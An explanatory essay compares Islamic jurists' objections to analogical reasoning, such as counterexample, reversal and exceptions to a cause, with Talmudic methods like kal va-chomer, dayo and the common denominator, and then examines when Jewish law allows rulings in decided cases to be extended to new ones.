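| Objection | The opponent's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial (mumana'a) | Is the ruling in the source case, or another premise, true? | A jurist compares prayer to fasting because both are acts of the body alone. The opponent denies this of fasting, since an old person who cannot fast may give money to the poor instead. |
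| Demand for proof (mutalaba) | What shows that this feature is the cause? | A jurist says a father may marry off his adult daughter without her consent because she is a virgin. The opponent asks for proof that virginity is the reason. |
| Unsound basis (fasad al-wad') | Is the feature too general or vague? | A jurist says wine is unlawful because it is a drink. The opponent objects that this is too broad to explain the ban. |
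| Conceding the cause (al-qawl bi-mujab al-'illa) | Does the cause support this ruling or a different one? | A Hanafi says a retreat in a mosque needs a second act of worship, as standing at Arafat does on the pilgrimage, so the person must fast. A Shafi'i agrees about the second act but says it is forming an intention. |
| Counterexample (naqd) | Does the cause occur somewhere without the ruling? | A jurist says a Muslim owes alms on whatever he fully owns. The opponent points to property below the legal threshold, on which nobody owes alms. |
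| Reversal (qalb) | Does the cause support the opposite ruling? | A Hanafi says a sale of unseen goods is binding, as marriage is for a couple who have never seen each other. A Shafi'i replies that the buyer would then lose his right to cancel, because marriage carries no such right. |
| No effect ('adam al-ta'thir) | Does the feature make any difference to the ruling? | A jurist says wine is unlawful because of its smell. The opponent replies that the smell has no bearing on the ban. |
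| Difference (farq) | Do the two cases differ in a way that matters? | A jurist extends retaliation from deliberate to accidental killing. The opponent points out that the second killer had no intent. |
| Counter-analogy (mu'arada) | Does another analogy lead to the opposite ruling? | A jurist compares an adult virgin to a child. The opponent compares her to an adult who has been married before, and concludes that she must consent. |

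Difference is the easiest objection to raise, because any two cases differ somehow. Al-Ghazali therefore required the opponent to cite another case in which the difference affects the ruling. The difference must be more specific than the feature the two cases share, and it must not depend on some further condition. He also required the difference to separate the new case from every source case the proponent has cited. Other jurists disputed this because they disagreed about whether a proponent could cite more than one.

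### Answering a counterexample

A counterexample is a third case that has the proposed cause but not the ruling. Komath illustrates the objection with a dispute about inheritance. A man dies and leaves only a brother and a grandfather. The Hanafis give everything to the grandfather. Everyone agrees that a father would exclude the brother, and the Hanafis argue that a grandfather resembles a father in three ways:

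- He excludes a half-brother on the mother's side.
- He receives one-sixth of the estate in some situations.
- Inheritance law calls him a "root" of the deceased.

The Shafi'is have a counterexample to each. A son's daughter also excludes the maternal half-brother, and a grandmother can also receive a sixth, but neither has the standing of a father. A father who murders his son is still a "root" but inherits nothing from him.

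The Hanafis reply that the cause is all three features together, and that the ruling applies to every relative who has all three. This answers the counterexamples. But any two relatives share some combination of features that nobody else has, so the fact that this one fits only fathers and grandfathers is weak evidence that it is the cause. The Shafi'is can then demand proof that the combination matters.

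Komath finds four patterns of answer to a counterexample in the *Muntakhal*. The murderer shows how they work. Suppose a jurist says that fatherhood entitles a man to inherit from his son, and an opponent mentions the father who murdered him. The jurist has four possible replies:

1. The third case has a relevant difference: the murder blocks the inheritance.
2. The ruling in the third case is not what the opponent says it is: the murderer does inherit.
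3. The cause in the third case is not the same: the murderer is not a father in the relevant sense.
4. The cause has a part the jurist had not mentioned: it is fatherhood without having murdered the son.

Jurists agree that the murderer does not inherit, so the jurist cannot deny the ruling, and he cannot easily deny that the man is a father. He has to say either that the murder blocks the inheritance or that his original statement of the cause was incomplete.

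Komath's earlier article includes a fifth answer, equalization (taswiya). A proponent argues that a child's property is subject to alms like an adult's, because both are Muslims with full ownership. The opponent replies that an adult with too little property also has full ownership but owes nothing. The proponent answers that he meant only to show that the same rules apply to children and adults, not to explain why anyone owes alms. Al-Shirazi rejected this answer because the analogy still fails to identify the cause of the duty. Al-Juwayni and al-Ghazali accepted it. They seem right, since the question was whether children are liable at all, but the opponent can still argue that children differ from adults in a way that matters.

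The fourth answer is open to abuse, since a jurist can escape any counterexample by making his description of the cause long enough. Opponents used an objection called kasr ("breaking") against this. They remove an irrelevant part of the cause and look for a counterexample to the rest. For example, a jurist argues that people in danger must still pray on time, because they would have to make up the prayer if they missed it. No other prayer provides a counterexample. But the duty to make up missed worship applies to more than prayer, so the opponent replaces "prayer" with "act of worship". His counterexample is a menstruating woman, who does not have to fast during Ramadan but must make up the fasts she misses.

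### Can a cause have exceptions?

Jurists long disputed whether to call the murder an obstacle or add it to the cause, a debate known as takhsis al-'illa, "particularization of the cause". Some said a cause can be present while an obstacle prevents its ruling from applying. On their view, the murderer's fatherhood is still a cause of inheritance, but the murder stops it from taking effect. Others said that if the ruling is absent, the cause must be absent too, so an exception shows the jurist stated the cause wrongly.

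The dispute over exceptions split the Hanafi school. Al-Karkhi, al-Jassas, al-Dabusi and most Iraqi Hanafis accepted them, while al-Bazdawi, al-Sarakhsi and most other Hanafis in Transoxania, in Central Asia, rejected them. Songur (2006), in *Two Approaches to the Particularization of Effective Cause (Takhsis al-‘Illah)*, links the first group to the Mu'tazili school of theology in Baghdad and the second to the rival Maturidi school in Samarqand. *Diverging Paths* (2026) also treats the split as partly theological. The dispute extended beyond the Hanafi school. *“Tahsîs al-Illa” in Sarahsi’s Usul and Gazzali’s Mustasfa* contrasts al-Sarakhsi with al-Ghazali, a Shafi'i who accepted exceptions.

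The best argument against allowing exceptions to a cause is that they could make every cause irrefutable. In the inheritance dispute, a Hanafi could have kept "receives a sixth" as the cause and dismissed the grandmother as an exception. Another argument is that if a feature brings the ruling in one case but not in another, something must explain the difference, and a complete statement of the cause ought to include it.

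The argument for exceptions is that a complete statement of this kind mixes reasons for a ruling with the absence of reasons against it. Kinship is a reason for a father to inherit from his son. Murdering the son is a reason to disinherit the father, but not having murdered him is not a reason for the father to inherit. The Iraqi Hanafis also found exceptions useful because they sometimes set aside a strict analogy in favor of a better result, a practice called istihsan. Al-Jassas explained some of these departures as exceptions to a cause.

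The murderer is disinherited under both theories, so decided cases cannot show which is right. The theories differ over who must prove what in a new case. If causes can have exceptions, a jurist need only establish fatherhood, and his opponent must then prove that an obstacle exists. If causes cannot have exceptions, the jurist must rule out every possible obstacle before he can say the cause is present. Few jurists could do that, which is a good reason to allow exceptions.

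But the critics are right that an exception needs its own proof, from a text, consensus or an independently supported cause. Some counterexamples do refute a proposed cause. A Muslim who owns very little owes no alms because the duty depends on having enough wealth. "Full ownership" was therefore the wrong cause, not a correct cause that something blocked in his case. The murderer is different, because the law has a separate reason to disinherit him.

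### A debate that ended in a concession

Al-Juwayni and al-Shirazi held a second debate in Nishapur, on whether an adult virgin must consent to her marriage. Both were Shafi'is who headed famous colleges, al-Juwayni in Nishapur and al-Shirazi in Baghdad. Al-Subki, a fourteenth-century historian of the Shafi'i school, preserved both debates, and Siddiqui translates them.

Al-Shirazi first stated his ruling that a father may marry off an adult virgin without her consent, just as he may if she is a child. A questioner objected that the cause al-Shirazi gave, virginity, only repeated the description of the case. Al-Shirazi replied that the case was about an adult virgin, whereas virginity applied to children as well. He added that if the questioner doubted that virginity was the cause, he should ask for proof, and the questioner did.

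Al-Shirazi cited a saying of the Prophet that an unmarried woman has more right over herself than her guardian has. It adds that a virgin "should be asked for permission" and that her silence counts as permission. Al-Shirazi argued that since the Prophet contrasted the two women, the first must no longer be a virgin, and of the two, only she can decide for herself.

Al-Juwayni then took the opposing side. He suggested that the Prophet was contrasting two ways of consenting, speaking and staying silent. He argued that a woman needs a guardian when she is a child or insane, so an adult should be able to decide for herself, virgin or not.

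Al-Shirazi answered that "more right over herself" refers to the marriage contract, not to how a woman expresses consent. He added that an analogy based on maturity cannot override an unambiguous text. Al-Juwayni replied that the text was ambiguous, because he had just given another reading of it. He also denied that the loss of virginity was a suitable cause. Theft is a fitting reason to punish a thief, but he saw no such connection between a woman losing her virginity and having more right over herself.

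Al-Shirazi said that an unusual reading must still follow normal usage. An Arabic speaker can call a dull man a donkey, for example, but not a mule. He argued that when a lawgiver attaches a ruling to a description, as in the command to cut off a thief's hand, the description is the cause. God could make the loss of virginity a cause just as he made theft one. Al-Juwayni then conceded that an unambiguous text had removed the need for a virgin to consent aloud, and al-Shirazi replied that this proved his claim.

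That a virgin may not have to speak does not quite prove that her father can ignore a refusal, and the same saying tells him to ask her. Al-Juwayni could have granted the point about speech and still insisted on consent, which is the objection of conceding the cause. Siddiqui notes that al-Juwayni also neglected his own manual's advice to question how a report was transmitted or to produce a stronger text. The account of the prayer debate goes back to al-Shirazi and one of his students, and if the account of this debate does too, it may favor him.

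Al-Juwayni may not have believed the losing position he argued. In a late work, he agrees with al-Shirazi that a guardian can marry off a virgin of any age. Siddiqui suggests he may have argued the other side to test whether the school's doctrine had sound support.

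## How do Talmudic rules draw one feature out of several cases?

In a Muslim disputation, one jurist proposes a cause and another attacks it. In the Talmudic rules for interpreting scripture, the attack is part of the derivation. The rabbis propose a source case as a model for the new case, then look for a refutation (pirka), an objection that the model has a special feature the new case lacks. If they find one, they try to answer it with another source case.

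### Binyan av from one case

A binyan av from one case is a simple analogy:

- The source case has a certain ruling.
- The source case and the new case share a feature.
- The new case therefore has the same ruling.

The Talmud (Berakhot 35a) gives an example about blessings before food. The rabbis already had a source for a blessing over the produce of a vineyard. They reasoned that people enjoy this produce and also enjoy other foods, so other foods require a blessing too.

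*The Logic of Analogy* (Sion, 2023) points out a hidden step in arguments of this kind. To extend the requirement of a blessing from grapes to other foods, one must assume that everything people enjoy requires a blessing, and the only evidence for this is the vineyard case.

The rabbis refute the argument by pointing out that the owner of a vineyard must leave the small clusters of grapes for the poor, so perhaps the blessing applies only to produce with that obligation. Michael Abraham (also spelled Avraham), an Israeli rabbi, explains in his lecture *Tractate Sotah* that whoever makes a derivation must show that the conclusion follows, while whoever refutes it need only show that it might not. Al-Ghazali, as described above, asked more of an opponent who raised a difference.

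Rabbis argue in the same way from the Mishnah. Sion analyzes Rav Hisda's question of whether a squatter owes rent for living in someone's vacant premises without the owner's knowledge. The owner was not trying to rent them out, but the squatter would otherwise have paid for lodging. Rami bar Hama cited a Mishnah that requires an animal's owner to pay for the benefit when the animal eats produce left in the street. He thought that in both cases one person gains and the other loses nothing, presumably because anyone who leaves food in the street has effectively lost it already. Rava replied that the owner of the produce did lose something, so the Mishnah's case lacks the feature that was supposed to connect it with the squatter's.

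### Kal va-chomer and its limit

A kal va-chomer depends on a ranking of the two cases:

- The lighter case has a strict ruling.
- The new case is graver.
- The new case therefore has a ruling at least as strict.

The best-known example (Bava Kamma 25a) concerns damage by an ox. The rabbis call the damage "tooth" when the ox eats something, "foot" when it tramples something as it walks, and "horn" when it attacks. The owner's liability depends on where the damage happens.

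| Kind of damage | In the street | On the victim's property |
|---|---|---|
| Tooth or foot | nothing | full damages |
| Horn, by an ox with no record of goring | half damages | disputed |

Rabbi Tarfon argued that the law is lenient about tooth and foot in the street but requires full payment for them on the victim's property. Because the law is stricter about horn in the street, he concluded that it should require at least full payment in the disputed case, horn on the victim's property. The Sages answered with the principle of dayo, "it is enough", under which the conclusion of a kal va-chomer may not be stricter than its source. Since an owner pays half damages for horn in the street, they held that he also pays half on the victim's property.

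As OU Torah's *Bava Kamma* explains, Rabbi Tarfon then rearranged the argument to make foot the source. Horn is graver than foot, because the owner pays for horn damage in the street but not for foot damage. On the victim's property he pays in full for foot, so he must also pay in full for horn. This conclusion is no stricter than its new source, but the Sages still applied dayo. They may have thought that the argument had not really changed, since the only evidence that horn is graver is still the half payment in the street.

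The rabbis found dayo in the story of Miriam (Numbers 12). A daughter whose father had spat in her face would be in disgrace for seven days. By kal va-chomer, a rebuke from God should mean fourteen, but God shut Miriam out of the camp for only seven.

Rabbi Tarfon accepted dayo in Miriam's case. According to Hadran's *Bava Kamma 25*, he rejected it only where it would leave the kal va-chomer with no effect. No verse had set a period for a divine rebuke, so even after dayo removed seven of the fourteen days, the inference still established the other seven. In the case of the ox, the Torah already requires half damages. The inference adds only the other half, which dayo would remove. The Sages' view seems better, since already knowing that half payment is due doesn't make the comparison stronger evidence for full payment.

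The ranking can also be questioned. If an owner pays only half for horn on the victim's property, as the Sages hold, then horn looks lighter there than tooth and foot. One could then argue that since he pays for horn in the street, he should surely pay for tooth and foot there too. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 26* reports that the Talmud considers this reversed argument and others like it, and rejects them based on verses. The table alone does not show which kind of damage is graver, although logicians have since built a formal model on tables of this sort.

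### The common denominator from two cases

When one model is refuted, the rabbis can add a second. In the discussion of blessings, they turn from the vineyard to standing grain, which also requires a blessing but has no clusters to leave for the poor. Grain has its own special feature, the dough offering that people must set aside when they bake with it, but the vineyard requires a blessing without one. The rabbis conclude that the common denominator (tzad ha-shaveh) of the two cases is that people enjoy the produce, and that anything people enjoy requires a blessing.

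| Source of food | Clusters for the poor | Dough offering | People enjoy it | Used on the altar | Blessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vineyard | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Standing grain | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other foods | no | no | yes | no | ? |

Two models can together support an inference that neither supports alone, which is odd because a separate explanation for each would also fit. The vineyard may require a blessing because of the clusters, and the grain because of the dough offering, in which case other foods would not require one. Abraham defends the inference in *A Further Look at ‘the Common Denominator’ (Column 346)* by appealing to simplicity. An explanation based on one feature, enjoyment, is simpler than one based on either of two, so it is the better explanation. He compares this to scientific reasoning, where if a stone and a branch both fall, we attribute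 their falling to the mass they share rather than to one being stone and the other being natural.

The same reasoning explains why an objector who wants to refute a common denominator has to find another feature that both models have and the new case lacks. In Berakhot, the rabbis object that wine and grain are both used on the altar. The rule "things used on the altar require a blessing" is as simple as "things people enjoy require a blessing", but it excludes most other foods. Both rules fit wine and grain, so we can't tell from those two cases which rule is right.

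One remedy is to add a third model. The Torah sets the death penalty for cursing a parent, and an early rabbinic commentary looks for a verse that prohibits the act. The Torah prohibits cursing a judge or a leader, who are, like one's father, "among your people". But both are also eminent, and perhaps that is why one may not curse them. The commentary therefore adds the prohibition on cursing the deaf, whom it describes as the most wretched of people. Avraham, in *Mishpatim (5765)*, gives several readings of this passage. On the plainest reading, the three cases together show that neither eminence nor wretchedness matters, so the prohibition covers everyone among the people, including fathers.

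Refutations also help the derivation in one respect. The Talmud has a rule that when two verses teach the same thing, interpreters may not extend it to other cases, because one verse would have been enough if the ruling were meant to be general. Abraham explains in his lecture that refutations remove this difficulty by showing that both verses were necessary. The clusters would have prevented anyone from deriving the blessing over grain from the vineyard, and the dough offering would have prevented anyone from deriving the blessing over grapes from grain.

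### Objects blown off a roof

The rabbis also apply the method to damages. The tractate Bava Kamma opens with a Mishnah that lists four primary categories of damage: the ox, the pit, fire, and the maveh, a term whose meaning the rabbis disputed. The Mishnah then contrasts them. For example, fire is not alive, and a pit, unlike the others, does not cause damage by moving about. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 6* translates the common denominator as "it is their typical manner to cause damage, and their safeguarding is upon you".

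The Talmud's anonymous editors ask what this general rule adds to the examples. Modern readers might instead ask why the examples are needed, since the rule seems to make them unnecessary. In *‘The Common Denominator’ and ‘Conceptual Construction’ (Column 347)*, Abraham takes the editors' question as a sign that they trusted analogy from examples more than deduction from rules.

Abaye answers that the statement adds the case of someone who leaves a stone, a knife or a load on his roof, from which an ordinary wind blows it down. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 6* gives the original text with an English translation. The argument runs as follows:

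1. If the objects do damage as they fall, they are just a case of fire. The wind carries them as it carries fire, and their owner had to guard them. The common denominator adds nothing.
2. Suppose instead that they do damage after landing, when someone trips over them. If the owner has given up ownership, they seem to be just a case of a pit, which is a hazard from the start and which the person who dug it had to guard.
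3. If he has kept ownership, they are still a pit according to the rabbi Shmuel, who derives liability for every obstacle in the street from the pit.
4. The editors go back to the ownerless objects and find a difference. No outside force plays a part in a pit, but the wind brought these objects down.
5. "Fire will prove" that this does not matter. Wind carries fire too, and the person responsible for the fire still pays.
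6. Fire has a special feature of its own, which is that it normally moves about and does damage. The fallen objects lie still.
7. "A pit will prove" that this does not matter either, since a pit also lies still and the person responsible for it pays. "The argument returns", and the owner of the objects is liable.

The original text stops there without naming a shared feature. The English translation adds that liability comes from the common denominator of pit and fire. This is a reasonable inference because the whole discussion is about what the Mishnah's common denominator includes. The objects are ownerless at the end, although Abraham's essay *Mishpatim* says that the owner had not renounced them. The difference matters because some versions of the Mishnah include "your property" in the common denominator, and ownerless objects can't literally be anyone's property. A pit in the street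 isn't literally the property of the person responsible for it either, but the Torah treats it as if it were.

Three other rabbis suggest different cases, and the editors analyze each in the same way.

| New case | Why it is not just a pit | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Objects blown off a roof (Abaye) | The wind played a part. | Wind also carries fire. |
| An obstacle that passersby or animals kick to a new place (Rava) | The person's own act did not cause the damage. | The owner of an ox does not cause its damage by his own act. |
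| Waste water released into the street in the rainy season (Rav Adda bar Ahava) | The person had permission. | An ox may also be in the street. |
| A wall or tree that falls after a court's deadline for removing it (Ravina) | Nobody built or planted it as a hazard. | An ox is not a hazard from the start. |

In all four, the editors object that the fire or the ox moves about and does damage, and they answer with the pit.

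The fifth step of Abaye's case is open to question. Another passage (Bava Kamma 60a) exempts someone who blows on a flame that the wind also fans, if his own breath would not have been enough. Fire therefore seems to show that a person is liable when the wind spreads a hazard, but not when it helps to create one. Joseph B. Soloveitchik, a leading twentieth-century Talmudist, discusses this problem in lecture notes included in AlHaTorah's *בבא קמא ו׳*. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, seems to avoid it by treating the stone as a hazard from the moment someone leaves it on the roof, because that person should have expected an ordinary wind. On this view, the wind only brings an existing hazard closer to its victim. The Tosafot, medieval commentaries written after Rashi, hold that the wind helped to create the hazard, and Soloveitchik does not resolve the difficulty this raises for them.

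Under Rashi's explanation, liability depends on what the owner should have foreseen. That fits a ruling in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 29* that exempts someone who puts jugs on a roof to dry if an unusual wind blows them down.

### Conceptual construction and the laws a new case inherits

Abraham doubts that the roof case is a true common denominator. In his view, the objects in the street are essentially a pit, because they do damage by lying where someone trips over them. The case of fire adds only that the wind is no excuse. He calls this "conceptual construction," in which one source case supplies the substance of the ruling and another removes an obstacle to applying it.

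His clearest example comes from the laws of the Sabbath. The Jerusalem Talmud (also called the Palestinian Talmud) holds a person liable for winnowing if he spits and the wind carries the spittle. But winnowing means separating grain from chaff, and spitting doesn't separate anything. Rabbi Menashe of Ilya, a student of the Vilna Gaon, explained that the offense is moving something four cubits in a public place. In his view, the Talmud cites winnowing only to prove that a person is liable for work he does with the help of the wind. Throwing an object and winnowing grain have little in common besides being prohibited, so it is hard to find a shared feature that could explain the ruling.

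For contrast, Abraham cites a traditional example of binyan av from two verses. The commands about the lamps of the sanctuary and about sending impure people out of the camp both contain the word "command", and both took effect immediately and for future generations. The rabbis conclude that any law introduced by this word does the same. The two source cases contribute the same thing, and neither is more important.

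The distinction affects which exemptions the new case inherits. Someone responsible for a fire does not pay for goods that were hidden from view, while someone responsible for a pit does not pay for utensils or for a person's death. Suppose that a donkey trips over the fallen stone, breaks the pots it is carrying and crushes a young goat hidden in a sack. The medieval authorities' positions would lead to different payments:

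| Position | Broken pots | Hidden goat |
|---|---|---|
| The new case has the exemptions of both pit and fire (Tosafot). | exempt | exempt |
| The new case has all the laws of a pit (the Rosh). | exempt | liable |
| The new case has neither set of exemptions. | liable | liable |

The Rosh, Rabbi Asher ben Yehiel, also reports that some authorities were in doubt. Abraham thinks they were unsure whether to give the new case both sets of exemptions or neither.

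If pit and fire are equal sources, it makes sense to give the stone the exemptions of both. The pit alone cannot establish liability for hidden goods, because it was not enough to establish any liability for the stone. The Rosh's ruling is harder to explain on that assumption, but it makes sense if the pit is the real source and fire only removes an objection. In the same way, Abraham infers that the wind may carry one's spittle on a festival, when carrying is permitted but winnowing is not.

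He also cites the wording of the passage, which stops at "the argument returns" without the usual statement of what the cases have in common. This is weak evidence, because the editors may have been abbreviating. In Rava's case, on the same page, they add the next phrase of the formula, that one case is not like the other, but still do not name a shared feature. The pattern of the four cases is better evidence for his view, since each new case is a hazard in the street and the pit is always the first model.

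Soloveitchik explains the Rosh's ruling without a special type of inference. He suggests that for the Rosh, exemptions depend on how the damage happens, while for the Tosafot they depend on the hazard's legal category. The stone does damage by being in the way, as a pit does, so on the Rosh's view it has a pit's exemptions. This explanation is simpler than Abraham's but close to it, because Abraham also identifies the main source by how the damage happens.

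Conceptual construction still requires an argument that the second source applies. The Rosh held that winnowing is special because people normally do it with the wind, so it proves nothing about work they normally do without wind. Abraham concludes that the Rosh would probably have rejected Rabbi Menashe's explanation of spitting, even though he reasoned similarly about the roof.

### The objection that both models have a strict side

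A disputed objection can be raised against any common denominator. Ulla, a rabbi of the Talmud, held that someone who incurs both lashes and a payment for the same offense pays and is not flogged (Ketubot 32a). The Talmud's editors derive this from two source cases, a person who injures someone and witnesses who conspire to give false testimony. Each case is strict in its own way, since the assailant owes five kinds of compensation and a court can punish the witnesses without the usual prior warning. In both cases, however, the offender pays instead of being flogged, so the common denominator seems to support Ulla.

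The editors then object that both models "have a strict side". The Tosafot saw that if this objection were always valid, nobody could use the method, because in almost every common denominator each model has some special feature. That is why the rabbis needed two models. Rabbi Judah, an early sage, did reject the method.

Abraham's lecture describes three medieval attempts to limit the objection:

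- The Ritva applied it only when both strictnesses are so unusual that the Torah has nothing else like them.
- Nachmanides applied it only when the new case has no strictness of its own that the models lack.
- The Ra'ah applied it only to strictnesses closely connected with the ruling in question, such as special rules about lashes in an argument about lashes.

Abraham finds such answers forced and distinguishes legal features from factual ones. Owing five kinds of compensation is a legal feature, and some fact about the offense must explain it. The same fact might explain why conspiring witnesses need no warning. For example, both offenders may have meant to harm someone. If so, the models share a hidden feature that the new case may lack, which is the same problem as with the altar. The objection is weaker when the special features are themselves facts, such as lying still or moving with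 the wind.

As far as Abraham has checked, the objection always concerns legal features when it appears in the Talmud. But it is sometimes missing even when the features are legal. In Berakhot, for example, the clusters and the dough offering are both legal obligations, yet the rabbis raise an objection about the altar instead. Abraham argues that passages without the objection follow Rabbi Judah, who would make the objector prove that the hidden fact exists. This is possible, but then a missing objection can never count against the theory.

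### Finding the feature or ruling out rivals

The exchange of refutations rules out rival explanations but does not by itself identify the operative feature. The case of fire shows that a person can be liable even when the wind played a part, and the case of the pit shows that he can be liable for something that lies still, but the reason for liability may differ between the two cases. Al-Ghazali made a similar point about wine when he said that one ruling can have several causes.

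Abraham's appeal to simplicity favors a single reason but cannot guarantee it, and one of his own examples shows why. If an animal dies through someone's fault, its owner keeps the carcass and bears any further loss in its value (Bava Kamma 10b–11a). The rabbis derive this from three source cases, each with a special feature:

- A person strikes and kills an animal, which is uncommon.
- A paid guardian is negligent and the animal dies, so the loss happens by itself.
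- An animal dies in a pit, where the person's property does the damage.

Abraham suggests that the rule applies whenever any one of these three features is present. It does not apply to a thief or a robber, whose damage is common, direct and personal. A simpler explanation would be that all three source cases involve damage and a carcass, but theft and robbery do too. Without the ruling on thieves and robbers, someone who preferred the simpler explanation would have chosen the wrong one.

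The rabbis had better evidence for a shared feature in the case of the roof, because the Mishnah had already stated one. The editors also repeat part of it when they discuss the pit. They describe the pit a little differently in each of the four cases, sometimes as a hazard from the start and once as something that commonly does damage, but they always add that its "safeguarding is upon you", and they say the same of fire. This counts against Abraham's claim that pit, fire and the fallen objects share no feature. His earlier essay is more cautious on this point.

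However, having to guard something is very close to being liable for it. The phrase does not settle whether a person must guard against an ordinary wind, or against passersby who kick an obstacle down the street. The refutations and replies settle such questions by testing whether the distinctive features of a new case excuse the person.

In at least two of the four cases, the rabbis already knew that the defendant was liable. Rav Adda cites an earlier rabbinic tradition about waste water, and Ravina cites a Mishnah about the wall and the tree. The derivation only explains these rulings. *Machloket as Identification* (2026), a draft paper on Talmudic disputes, argues that people can agree on a rule without settling the reason for it, and that disputed rulings on smaller points help to distinguish the possible reasons. In the case of the objects on the roof, everyone in the medieval dispute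 accepts that the owner is liable, and their disagreement about why shows only when the damage includes broken pots or hidden goods.

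## When may a decided case be extended in Jewish law?

A student who watches a rabbi decide a case learns the outcome but may misunderstand the reason, and so may rule wrongly when he compares a new case with it. The Talmud contains several warnings about such comparisons, and its editors had to explain how anyone could heed them and still decide new cases.

### A ban on comparing, and its limit

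The best-known warning is a baraita, an early rabbinic teaching not in the Mishnah. In Sefaria's translation of *Bava Batra 130b*, it forbids a person to derive halakha from a statement made in study or from a ruling in an actual case (ma'aseh) until the sages tell him that it is halakha for practice. He may then act on the ruling, "provided that he does not compare" it with other cases.

The editors quote the baraita because two rabbis had disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Rabbi Zerika reported that Rabbi Judah the Prince had declared the halakha to follow a certain earlier sage. Rabbi Abba corrected him, saying that Rabbi Judah had ruled that way in an actual case. The editors explain that one rabbi preferred a ruling in principle and the other a ruling in practice. Under the baraita, neither kind of ruling is enough on its own.

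Washofsky explains in *The Woodchopper Revisited* how theoretical teaching and real cases can each mislead. A teacher who is only discussing theory might think harder, and rule differently, if a real case came before him. A student who sees a real case may misunderstand the teacher's reasoning and apply the ruling where it does not belong. If the sages confirm that the halakha is for practice, the student at least knows that they endorse it.

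The ban on comparing puzzled the editors, who objected that we compare cases throughout the Torah. They quote the Babylonian sage Rav Ashi, who answered that the ban applies only to tereifot, animals that Jews may not eat because they have injuries that will kill them within twelve months. The reason, given in a second baraita, is that an animal may die from a cut on one side and survive a cut on the other.

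Rav Ashi's answer is a strained reading, since nothing earlier in the baraita is about animals. But he does identify a field where comparing cases is unsafe. Whether a wound is fatal depends on anatomy, so two wounds can look alike even though only one is fatal. Washofsky's example is that we can infer little about an injury to the liver from a similar injury to the lung.

Medieval authorities concluded that scholars may compare cases in every other field. Washofsky quotes Meir Halevi Abulafia, of thirteenth-century Spain, who argued that scholars must do so because the Talmud does not discuss every matter explicitly. The Rosh gave the same reason.

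Two stories on the same page of the Talmud show how teachers tried to control the use of their rulings. Rabbi Yohanan told a student not to act on his statements of the halakha unless he said they were for practice. Rava told two students that if they found a refutation of one of his rulings, they should bring it to him before tearing the ruling up. After his death they should not tear it up, since he might have had an answer, but should not learn from it either. For Rava, a ruling that seems mistaken can no longer serve as a model once nobody can ask him for the reason.

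### What an actual ruling can teach

Despite the baraita, many Jewish laws do come from actual cases. Jewish Virtual Library's *Ma'aseh*, an entry from the *Encyclopaedia Judaica*, gives an example from a small village near Jerusalem, where the sages accepted a bond of debt that witnesses had signed but not written. The Mishnah draws the same conclusion about a bill of divorce, which a husband must give to his wife. She may write it herself, provided that he gets witnesses to sign it. The witnesses' signatures make each document valid, so it doesn't matter who wrote it.

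The entry also counts a scholar's own conduct as ma'aseh. Rabbi Ishmael was careful about how he recited the Shema, in case students saw him and made his practice the law for generations.

The Talmud also records a rule that someone had wrongly drawn from a case (Bava Metzia 36a). Some gardeners left their spades with an old woman at the end of each day. One day they left them with one of the gardeners instead. He wanted to go to a celebration, so he left the spades with the old woman, and someone stole them from her. The other gardeners demanded compensation, and Rav, a leading Babylonian sage, ruled that the man owed nothing.

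People concluded from the case of the spades that Rav never held a guardian liable merely for passing the goods on to another guardian, supposedly because the second guardian is also a responsible person. Rabbi Yohanan held that the first guardian is liable, because the owner can say he trusted that guardian and nobody else. But Rav Hisda pointed out that Rav had never stated the rule people attributed to him. The gardeners in that case could hardly say that they did not trust the old woman, since they left their spades with her every day. Rav's ruling depended on this habit, and without it he too would have held the guardian liable.

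The mistake is easy to make because the old woman was a responsible person and the owners also regularly trusted her, so either fact could explain Rav's ruling. Anyone who heard only that Rav had excused a guardian who passed on some spades would have no reason to think of the owners' trust. This may be why rabbis in the Talmud sometimes respond to a reported rule by asking what actually happened.

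In the thirteenth century, Abraham, the son of Maimonides, held that the Talmud records so many cases in order to train scholars in weighing one matter against another. He thought judges should not simply apply the cases as they stand.

### Who may compare

Another warning, in Yevamot 109b, is about judges. Rabbi Isaac read a verse in Proverbs as threatening "evil upon evil" to anyone who "nails himself" to the law. The editors explain that this may be someone who studies Torah but neglects the other commandments, or a judge who decides a case by comparing it with another when he could have asked a greater scholar. The passage counters such confidence by advising a judge to imagine a sword at his loins and hell open beneath him. Rashi comments, according to Ohr Somayach's *Yevamot 107*, that the judge should go to his own teacher if he can.

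This warning became law. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, and the *Shulchan Arukh*, the standard sixteenth-century code, forbid a judge to rely on his own comparison if the city has a more knowledgeable judge. The Meiri, a Provençal commentator, thought a judge who did so deserved the sages' curse.

Washofsky points out that these authorities object to poor judges, not to the method. He infers that three kinds of people may still compare cases: a fully competent scholar, a lesser scholar with nobody better to ask, and a student whose teacher has given him permission to rule. The baraita in Bava Batra would make good sense as a rule of the same kind, without Rav Ashi's restriction to injured animals. A student who has asked for a ruling on one case has permission to act in that case, but not yet to decide which other cases resemble it.

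### Why a general rule is no safer

In Sefaria's translation of Eruvin 27a, Rabbi Yohanan teaches that "one may not learn from general statements", even from those that list their own exceptions. On his view, then, learning general rules is not a reliable way to avoid bad comparisons.

His example is the Mishnah's rule that women are exempt from positive commandments tied to a particular time. Yet women must eat matza on Passover, rejoice on festivals and attend the assembly held once every seven years. Another Mishnah allows any food except water and salt to serve as an eruv, a deposit of food that eases the Sabbath limits on walking and carrying. Truffles and mushrooms don't qualify either, though the Mishnah doesn't mention them. The Jerusalem Post's *Rules and exceptions* describes such rules as organizing principles rather than sources of law.

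In *The Casuistic Structure of the Talmud*, Abraham defends this distrust of rules. The Talmud has a rule that the halakha follows Rava against Abaye in all but six of their disputes. Maimonides sides with Abaye in several others, and later writers invented sub-rules to explain why. Abraham thinks these writers should have accepted that the rule was only approximate.

Abraham makes a similar point about divorce. The tractate Gittin discusses dozens of ways a husband might deliver the bill of divorce, such as putting it in his wife's courtyard, putting it in her slave's hand, or giving it to her but keeping ownership of the paper. Commentators have looked for one definition of "delivery" that gives the right answer in every case. Abraham considers the search almost hopeless and thinks a student learns the law more accurately from the cases.

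Abraham thinks cases are not enough by themselves, because nobody can compare two cases without some idea of what makes them alike. People misused the case of the spades because they had the wrong rule in mind when they read it. He describes a cycle in which scholars form a rule from examples, test it on new ones and correct it. This claim is more modest than the one his title suggests, and better.

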